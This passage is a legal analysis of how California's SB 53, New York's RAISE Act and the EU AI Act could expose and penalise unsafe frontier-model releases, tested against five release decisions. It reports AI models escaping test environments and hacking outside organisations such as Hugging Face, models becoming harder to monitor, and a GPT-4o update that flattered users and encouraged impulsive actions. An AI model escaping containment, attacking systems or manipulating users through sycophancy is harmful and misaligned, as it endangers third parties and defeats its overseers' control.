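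President Trump has tried to restrain the states by executive order. Executive Order 14365, which he signed in December 2025, targets "the most onerous and excessive" state AI laws and raises the possibility of suing states over them. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration would have to persuade a court that a particular law conflicts with the Constitution or with federal law. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act are hard to call onerous, since neither forbids a company to release a dangerous model.

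SB 53 gives way to federal law only "to the extent that it is preempted", and if a court strikes down one provision, the others remain in force. The act also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal agency. A company whose contract required it to keep certain weapons tests secret could therefore leave those results out of its transparency report without any action by Congress, and outsiders might not be able to tell.

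The effect of a preemption statute on enforcement would depend on its wording. If Congress displaced only state laws written specifically for AI developers, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would become unenforceable, but Bonta could continue his case against OpenAI because the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance rule apply to every business. If Congress also barred states from applying general laws to AI development, he would probably lose that case. Companies that want a single national standard have a strong interest in the broader version.

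### Free speech and trade secrets

The other legal threat is developers' argument that the Constitution protects them from having to publish this kind of information. The leading case is about a different California law, AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued Bonta three days before the law took effect, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

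xAI makes two main arguments. It says that its choice of data is valuable because competitors don't know it, so forcing the company to publish it destroys its property. It also says that the state is compelling it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment. The district court refused to suspend the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, an analysis for the privacy association IAPP, warns that the case could still set a precedent that invalidates or weakens transparency laws across the country.

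The property argument is much weaker against SB 53 because a developer may redact trade secrets from anything it publishes under the act. A company making the argument would have to explain why redaction isn't enough.

The speech argument is more serious. Courts usually let a state require businesses to publish plain facts about what they sell, and a release date or a test score is a plain fact. A state's power to make a company explain how it thinks about catastrophic risk is less certain. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order blocking a California rule that made online businesses report on how their products might expose children to harmful material. The court saw the rule as forcing companies to give opinions on a contested subject. A developer could make a similar argument against having to summarize whether its model might help someone build a weapon.

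California can reasonably distinguish SB 53 from the rule in *NetChoice*. That rule concerned what children might read or watch, so it pushed companies towards censoring lawful speech, whereas SB 53 concerns deaths, injuries and damage from weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control. A safety assessment of those risks looks more like the test results that states already require from makers of dangerous products. The state would have its strongest case when defending the parts of a transparency report that matter most for judging a launch, because whether a review took place and what result it recorded are matters of fact.

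Even if courts struck down the duty to publish, a developer that chose to advertise a safety review would still have to describe it truthfully, because the First Amendment doesn't protect false commercial claims. But the developer could lawfully say nothing, and the attorney general would then have no published promise to compare with the model's launch.

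## How the EU can enforce the duties

The European Commission can investigate a launch even if the developer has published no promises about it. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. The AI Office carries out most of this work. Suppose again that the invented developer has signed the Code, its chief scientist records a fail, and the chief executive launches the model anyway on March 1, 2027. To establish what happened, the Commission needs the chief scientist's verdict and the chief executive's approval, with their dates.

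### Alerts from the scientific panel (Article 90)

A panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. Its members include Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Code's safety chapter. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission may then use its other powers, though it can request documents without an alert.

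The panel can't compel a company to hand over records, but it can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work, if it justifies the request. An alert would probably be most useful if outside researchers found a dangerous ability in a model that its developer had called safe, because the Commission would then know which launch to examine. The panel held a special meeting on October 9 about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission.

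### Requests for documents (Article 91)

This power is the most likely to produce the two records. The Commission can demand the documentation that a developer prepares under Articles 53 and 55. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, it can also demand "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". Article 55 requires the company to mitigate systemic risks, and a failed review is direct evidence of whether it did. The company might object that the chief scientist's verdict isn't necessary because the Act doesn't require anyone to sign off on a launch, but that objection is weak given Article 55.

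The Commission has to specify the information it wants in a request, so the wording affects what the company must disclose. A company asked how it makes release decisions can send a description of its process. But if the Commission asks for every recommendation, objection and approval from the four weeks before March 1, an answer without the chief scientist's verdict would be incomplete, and the Commission can fine the company for that.

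Article 91 has no exception for trade secrets, and the confidentiality rules restrict only what the Commission may pass on. Two competition rulings suggest what a developer could still withhold. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand existing documents but couldn't force a company to admit an infringement. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010), the court refused to protect a company's exchanges with its in-house lawyer, although it does protect some correspondence with independent lawyers qualified in Europe.

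The same limits probably apply under the AI Act, but that is not settled. If they do, a memo from the developer's in-house lawyer about launching a model that failed its safety review could be available to EU regulators but not to California authorities.

An approval given by telephone would be harder to establish. The Commission could ask the company who approved the launch, but neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions interviewing employees or searching offices. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* describes a draft of the EU's digital omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, that dealt with physical inspections. The omnibus is now law, but the two articles still contain no such power.

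The same draft covered "simple requests", which a company didn't have to answer but could be fined for answering falsely. The AI Office used that phrase as the title of its first requests, sent on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Article 91 doesn't distinguish between kinds of request. In practice, though, the Commission may follow an unanswered request with another before a company risks a fine for not answering, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

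### Tests of the model (Article 92)

After consulting a board of member states' representatives, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient to assess compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

The European Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that host it, under the procedure set out in its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can also demand all the access the company gives its own employees. It can make the company switch off logging so that the company can't see which tests the evaluators run. The company may object that an expert isn't independent, but it may not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation.

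These tests would show what the model can do, but they wouldn't show who approved its launch. If evaluators repeated the invented developer's weapons test and the model failed, the Commission would have good reason to ask how the company had judged the risk acceptable. Evaluators would need the version released on March 1, because the company may have changed the model since then.

The records are more likely to come up before the tests begin. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" about internal testing, safeguards and other internal procedures. Article 92 doesn't provide for a fine if the company says little in that dialogue, so the Office would do better to put its important questions in an Article 91 request.

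### Orders to reduce risk or withdraw a model (Article 93)

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" three kinds of measure, but a company that ignores a request can be fined. The first is an order to comply with the Act. For this measure, the European Commission's *Article 93* page lists Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation and with representatives in the EU, but not Article 55.

For dangerous models, the Commission therefore has to rely on the other two measures listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*. It can order a company to reduce a risk if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The text sets no test for restriction, withdrawal or recall beyond the general condition that any measure must be necessary and appropriate.

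None of these orders would by itself reveal the chief scientist's verdict. But a company may offer commitments to avoid an order, and the Commission can make them legally binding. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to settlements in EU competition law. The invented developer could promise never to launch a model without a recorded pass and to send each verdict to the Office. The safety gate would then be a legal obligation, and the developer couldn't remove it by rewriting its framework. If the developer broke the promise, the Commission could also reopen a closed case.

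In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. The implementing regulation allows interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The AI laws in California and New York include no comparable power. But the Commission must first make at least a preliminary finding that the company has broken the Act, which may be difficult before the company has sold anything. It would also have to learn of the failed review in time. Since the Model Report may not arrive until launch day, the warning would probably have to come from an employee.

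### Fines (Article 101)

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four grounds: breaking the relevant rules of the Act, failing to answer a document request properly, ignoring an Article 93 measure, and refusing access for an evaluation. The Commission can fine a company only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. The chief scientist's recorded fail would be important evidence on that point because it would show what the company knew at launch.

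For a developer with €30 billion in turnover, 3% is €900 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Highest EU fine |
|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €3 billion | €90 million | €90 million |
| €30 billion | €900 million | €900 million |

The maximum fines in California and New York don't rise with a company's size. For the three violations in the earlier example, a developer would pay at most $3 million in California and probably no more than $7 million in New York. Leaving exchange rates aside, a California court would have to count 900 violations to reach €900 million. A smaller frontier developer, with $400 million in revenue, faces no penalty under either state's AI law for a reckless launch, but the Commission could fine it €15 million.

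Article 101 sets the same 3% ceiling for all four grounds, although Christoph gives a lower one, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that refuse information or access. Under Article 101, a large developer that gave the Commission incomplete answers, as California's attorney general says OpenAI gave him, would risk as large a fine for those answers as for the underlying breach. It is less clear whether the Commission could fine a company for a misleading Model Report, because the ground on misleading information appears alongside document requests, and signatories send Model Reports without a request. The Office could reduce this doubt by formally asking the company to confirm what it had written.

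Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company can see the documents the findings mention, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole file. Anyone who claims that a document contains business secrets may have to justify the claim and describe each redaction. The Commission can disclose confidential information if there is an overriding interest. But the implementing regulation doesn't require it to publish the evidence, so the public might learn of a fine without seeing the chief scientist's verdict.

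The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the conduct is ongoing, the five years start when it ends. Each document request restarts the period, normally up to a total of ten years. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### What signing the Code changes

The Commission focuses on a signatory's commitments and sends it fewer requests. It must also take those commitments into account when it sets a fine under Article 101, though the article doesn't specify whether they should reduce the fine. A company that kept its commitments but still broke the Act would have a good argument for a lower fine. If a company promised to proceed only when the risks were acceptable and then ignored its own failed test, its signature might count against it.

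But breaking the Code isn't one of the four grounds, so the Commission would have to show that the override also broke the Act, most likely Article 55. The Code's detail would help the Commission, since a company that had agreed to a standard for adequate mitigation would struggle to argue later that the standard was unreasonable.

### Older models and the digital omnibus

Providers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission's full enforcement powers over those models begin the same month, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The Commission could then ask whether an older model's current safeguards are adequate, but the original decision to release it predates the duties.

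The EU adopted the digital omnibus in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026). The regulation kept the powers to request information and evaluate models, as well as the 3% ceiling on fines. In May, before the text was final, Christoph expected it to give the AI Office more work, including supervising products that companies build on their own models.

The AI Office has few people to enforce the duties. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A report that Christoph cites recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

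### What the Commission has done since August

The first requests, on August 24, covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. The Commission also asked how developers take outsiders' safety recommendations into account, Euractiv reported. Of the Commission's known questions, this is the closest to asking about a release decision, because the answer could show whether a warning from outside testers has ever changed a launch. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

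In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had hacked other organizations during tests, had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. The Office also asked whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

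By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for further information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to use all its powers if necessary, including fines and removing models from the market, and to build the capacity to check what companies declare about themselves.

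Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. If proceedings open, a fine is unlikely to follow quickly. Christoph notes that the Commission's early cases against large platforms under another law, the Digital Services Act, produced no fines in their first year.

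### Does the Act reach testing before release?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified this exemption as the main legal question in the two cases.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that he also thought it a stretch to treat a model's escape from a test as putting it into service. The Act's definitions support him. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis from China, notes that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before release, and that a "provider" is someone who places a model on the market. OpenAI never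 meant to release the prototype that drove the Hugging Face attack.

A Commission official, also quoted by Bot Mutiny, agreed that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing. But the official argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has EU customers. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

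The Commission could also argue that the exemption doesn't apply because it doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents reached real systems. That argument would be difficult to make, since the Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory and the agents escaped by accident.

Scannell's reading is better for a model that its developer never sells, because the Commission's argument depends on harm in the EU, while the exemption depends on whether the model is on the market. The Commission would have a stronger case over any model that was already on sale in the EU when it took part in an attack. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the power to fine began on August 2. OpenAI could therefore also argue that a fine would be retroactive unless the Commission found a breach that continued after that date.

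The exemption is much less of an obstacle to investigating a launch. Once the invented developer starts selling its model on March 1, it has to show that it assessed and mitigated the risks, and its February tests are the main evidence of whether it did. The Commission could then request the chief scientist's verdict under Article 91, even though the chief scientist wrote it during testing.

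## Five release decisions tested against the duties

SB 53 was in force for only one of these five decisions, Anthropic's announcement of November 2026. The other four predate all three regimes, so we consider what each law would have revealed if it had applied. We assume that every company was a large developer that had signed the EU Code, and that every model was large enough to be covered. This assumption favors the state laws, because GPT-4 was probably too small to be covered by them. OpenAI has never published how much computing power it used to train the model, but outside estimates are well under the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations.

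### Bing in India, 2022

In 2022, Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India, according to a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes their findings, which draw on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the safety board the two companies had set up to review AI systems before release. Windows Central links the episode to Sam Altman's brief removal as OpenAI's chief executive and adds that the company's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

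The evidence that Microsoft tested the chatbot in India is stronger than the evidence that approval was missing. Fortune (2023) reported that people there had used the chatbot months before it told a New York Times columnist that it was in love with him. Semafor pointed out that Microsoft didn't at first reveal the test.

If the New Yorker's account is right, no review took place before the test. A transparency report should reveal that, but it isn't clear that either company would have owed one. SB 53 places the duty on the company that trained the model, which was OpenAI. OpenAI could argue that it gave Microsoft the model for development and evaluation, which the law exempts, and that Microsoft released it to the public against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft could argue that it hadn't trained GPT-4. OpenAI probably did deploy the model, in the law's sense, by giving it to Microsoft for use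 in a commercial search engine, but a court could accept both companies' arguments.

Either company might also argue that the Indian users were evaluating the model. A company that wants feedback has some claim to be evaluating, but the argument would be a stretch here because these people had come to Bing to search the web and reportedly didn't know they were testing anything. If courts accepted it, a developer could avoid publishing anything by calling its first month of public use a test.

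New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* would probably not have applied, because its duties cover only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". The EU's launch duties wouldn't have started either, because nobody was offering the model in Europe yet.

The most likely legal ground would be a breach of the company's own framework, if the framework had mentioned the joint board. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies had set capability thresholds that triggered a review "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". If a framework covered by SB 53 had included that sentence, an unreviewed public test would have been unlawful.

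Microsoft also wrote that it had used this process for GPT-4. That statement could be literally true even if the review came after the India test, but most readers would assume the review came first. If a company covered by SB 53 wrote such a sentence today, a prosecutor could reasonably call it misleading.

### GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o was its first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, according to the Sun Journal. Testers completed the evaluations in one week, despite complaints from employees. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* cites three Washington Post sources who described pressure on the safety team to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

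A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed to the Post that the tests took a week and said that was enough time to complete them, according to Barrett Media's *OpenAI Employees Believe Company Rushed Safety Protocol on GPT4-Omni* (2024). Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reports that a spokesperson conceded the launch was stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners.

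This makes the failure hard to classify. If the representative is right, OpenAI finished the review and the model passed, as most of the staff had expected. The party invitations suggest that nobody had planned for a bad result, though they don't prove that the leaders would have ignored one. A fixed launch date also puts pressure on reviewers to pass the model.

The state laws would have required earlier disclosure about GPT-4o. OpenAI launched the model on May 13, 2024, and published its system card in August. SB 53 would have required a transparency report by launch day, but that report could have summarized the tests and results without disclosing that the testing took a week. Unless OpenAI's framework promised longer testing, the one-week test would not have been a breach.

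The AI Office would have been in a much better position, because one week of testing would have stood out in a Model Report against the 20 business days that the Code suggests. The Office would have known about the short testing by early June, even if OpenAI had used the Code's extension. But the 20 days are only a suggestion, so the Commission would still have had to show that the shorter testing did not satisfy Article 55.

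The evidence came from employees who spoke anonymously to a newspaper, which published its story in July, two months after the launch. The complaint that "we basically failed at the process" comes close to alleging that the company broke its framework. Today SB 53 would protect a safety evaluator who instead took that complaint to California's attorney general, if she reasonably believed that the company had done so.

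### Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, labeled it experimental and published no model card. On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated April 16, 22 days after the launch.

*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager". According to Dataconomy (2025), AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford told reporters that no one could verify Google's safety commitments because the company had published so little, and weeks late.

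Nobody has shown that Google's claim about earlier testing was false, so the safety review may have worked well. The failure was in publication, which the state laws address better than any other problem in these five cases. Any reader could have noticed on release day that the transparency report was missing, and an attorney general could have proved the violation from the release and publication dates, without a subpoena.

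Google's best defense would have been that it labeled the model "experimental". *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's list of these documents, states in a footnote that an earlier model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, "was released as an experimental model only". That suggests the company saw the label as a reason not to publish a card. But SB 53 has no exception for experimental models or previews, and its exemption for development and evaluation hardly fits a model offered to paying subscribers.

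The late card might not have satisfied SB 53 anyway. Google promised in it to publish more reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon", which suggests that the card lacked some of the results the law would have required.

In its updated card of May 9, Google replaced the introduction's promise of further reports with a note that it may update its cards from time to time. The company appears to have provided a longer report in late June, according to a later Fortune article (2025) about British lawmakers who accused it of a breach of trust. Google told the lawmakers that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. SB 53 would have required Google to make the extent of that testing public in March.

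In the EU, Google would have had to give the AI Office a Model Report on launch day. With the full extension of 15 business days, the deadline would have been April 15, one day before the date on the card. The required interim report would have let the AI Office examine Google's reasons for the release while the public was still waiting for a card.

### The flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it had become excessively flattering. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI said that its automated evaluations had looked good and that the few users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

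OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later admitted that "this was the wrong call" (FXStreet, 2025). It acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to the passage quoted by lennxa, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was giving automated tests and user trials more weight than the experts' judgment. That seems right, but the override was informal. The testers had no pass mark to apply, and nobody seems to have recorded a fail. A company can ignore a comment like "slightly off" more easily than a failed test, which is a good argument for turning such doubts into formal findings before launch.

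California and New York would have learned nothing from their AI laws. Flattery isn't one of the incidents those laws count toward catastrophic risk, and the known harm was far below the threshold. The update would have needed a new transparency report only if OpenAI considered it a substantial modification, and that report would have summarized tests for weapons and cyberattacks, which were unrelated to the testers' doubts. The most likely legal ground for action would have been general consumer protection law, and only if OpenAI had misdescribed the product or its testing to customers.

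The EU rules cover a little more, because signatories must always assess the risk of harmful manipulation. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists, as one reason for a company to reassess its framework, that a model has developed "materially changed capabilities and/or propensities" and its systemic risks may have changed as a result. A chatbot that starts encouraging impulsive behavior has plainly changed its propensities. OpenAI could reply that accidental flattery isn't manipulation on a systemic scale, and it might win that argument.

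A Model Report might not have helped much either. OpenAI would have had to include all its relevant results, but it had never tested for sycophancy. The AI Office would therefore have seen the same reassuring numbers as OpenAI's managers, possibly without the testers' misgivings.

The public learned of the testers' doubts because users noticed the flattery and OpenAI then chose to explain it. Its account includes what the reviewers thought, which evidence the company preferred, and why. The required documents usually omit this information. If the doubts had been about safeguards against biological weapons, ordinary users would probably have noticed nothing, and OpenAI would have had much less reason to publish an explanation.

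OpenAI afterwards promised to consider blocking updates over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, as Franzen reported for VentureBeat. SB 53 would require a company to keep such a promise only if it appeared in the company's framework, and of the four subjects, only deception is obviously connected to catastrophic risk.

### Anthropic's delayed training run, November 2026

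On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He added that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects and that its current models remain available.

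None of the four failures applies here. According to Amodei, Anthropic found its precautions inadequate and held back. But the announcement doesn't establish that the company has a binding review. The paragraph leaves out what the higher standard is, who will decide whether Anthropic has met it, and what will happen if it hasn't by January. The decision could have come from a binding review, or it could have been a choice that Anthropic may never repeat.

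Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wants AI companies to pause research and development as soon as possible. An earlier objection from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, is more relevant to judging a safety gate. After AI companies temporarily slowed some of their work over the summer, he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down.

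#### A stopped model leaves almost no paperwork

The state laws don't require Anthropic to disclose anything to the public about its decision to hold off on training the model. The duty to publish a transparency report begins when a developer deploys a model. Anthropic also has no internal-use risk to summarize for the new model, since nobody can use a model that doesn't exist yet, and it has no incident to report. If it had trained the model and launched it with inadequate precautions, it would have had to publish an account of its tests.

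The same is largely true of a finished model that hasn't been released. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in August 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of a model called Astra out of concern that hackers could use it to outmatch human defenders. If OpenAI's staff were already using Astra, state officials might have received a summary of any assessment of that internal use, but the public had only the company's announcement. When a developer releases a delayed model, it has to publish a transparency report, but the report has to mention the delay only if the delay was a step taken to fulfill the developer's framework.

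This asymmetry distorts the public record because the best evidence that a review is binding is a launch it stopped, and the American laws don't require a company to disclose such a launch. A company that holds back a model out of caution therefore gets credit only if it publicizes the decision, and a company that is behind schedule can claim it delayed for safety. Amodei conceded the general problem in a September essay, writing of Anthropic's safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

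California does have one way to test Anthropic's claim. The announcement is a statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so the false-statement rule should cover it. If, hypothetically, late chip deliveries would have pushed the start to January anyway, presenting the delay as a safety measure would be misleading. The attorney general could try to prove this with training schedules, delivery records and internal messages from the autumn. A safety employee who knew the real reason could report it to him as a violation of SB 53.

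The case would still be difficult. Amodei wrote that the delay was "primarily" to improve security and alignment, so a secondary commercial motive wouldn't make the statement false. The good-faith exception would also help the company, and the attorney general would need some reason to investigate. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, critics could compare OpenAI's system card with its published framework, but outsiders here have nothing to compare the announcement with.

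If Anthropic starts training in January, outsiders should find it easier to check whether the company claims to have met the higher standard. A specific claim, such as that it completed a named security upgrade, would be much easier to test than a general assurance that it is now satisfied.

#### Do the EU's development duties narrow the gap?

The Code's duties partly cover decisions made before release. Signatories must assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, including before it goes on the market. They run lighter evaluations at points defined by, for example, training compute or the stage of development. The rule that they proceed only if the risks are acceptable also applies to development, so it covers a decision to begin pretraining. Anthropic, a signatory, could describe its delay as holding back under that rule.

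Anthropic should therefore have some record of the decision. The AI Office could ask whether the company made a formal finding in the autumn about the next model's risks, who made it, and what would have to change before training could start. SB 53 doesn't require such a finding or any record of it.

However, the Code does not ensure that the AI Office would hear about a stopped model without asking. A developer that abandons a model halfway through training does not have to complete the full risk assessment or submit a Model Report. The Office may learn from an Article 52 notice that a large model is coming. But Samwald and colleagues treat information about future plans as "subject to change", and postponing the start date would not break a commitment.

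Signatories can give ranges or probability distributions when they estimate when their models will reach the next risk tier, so most estimates would be too imprecise to reveal a six-week delay. A developer that never sells the model can also argue that the Act's research and development exemption puts the matter outside the Commission's authority.

Embedded evaluators would narrow the gap more effectively. These outsiders work inside a company with access like an employee's, so they could see a canceled training run as easily as a launch. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic has begun working with them. The arrangement is voluntary for now, but Amodei proposes making embedded evaluators part of federal or other frontier AI legislation.

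### The five cases compared

The table assumes that each law had applied to the decision and that the company had signed the EU Code.

| Decision | Kind of failure | California | New York | EU | Likeliest legal ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India, 2022 | Reportedly no review before the test | Missing transparency report, if the test counts as deployment | Probably outside the law's scope | No Model Report until a European launch | Breach of a framework that required the joint board's review |
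| GPT-4o launch, May 2024 | Rushed and possibly unfinished review; OpenAI says it was complete | Public report on launch day, which could omit the length of the tests | Same as California | Model Report showing the AI Office how short the tests were, by early June | Article 55; in the states, only a framework that promised longer tests |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Late publication; no evidence that the review failed | Missing report, visible to anyone on launch day | Same as California | Model Report to the AI Office on launch day, or an interim version without delay | Failure to publish a required document |
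| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Informal override of testers' doubts | Nothing about the doubts, because the harm was not catastrophic | Same as California | Perhaps a new assessment of manipulation risk | Consumer protection law, if OpenAI misled customers |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | None known | No report; the announcement must not be misleading | Same as California | Records of the decision, if the AI Office asks for them | False-statement rule, if the stated reason was untrue |
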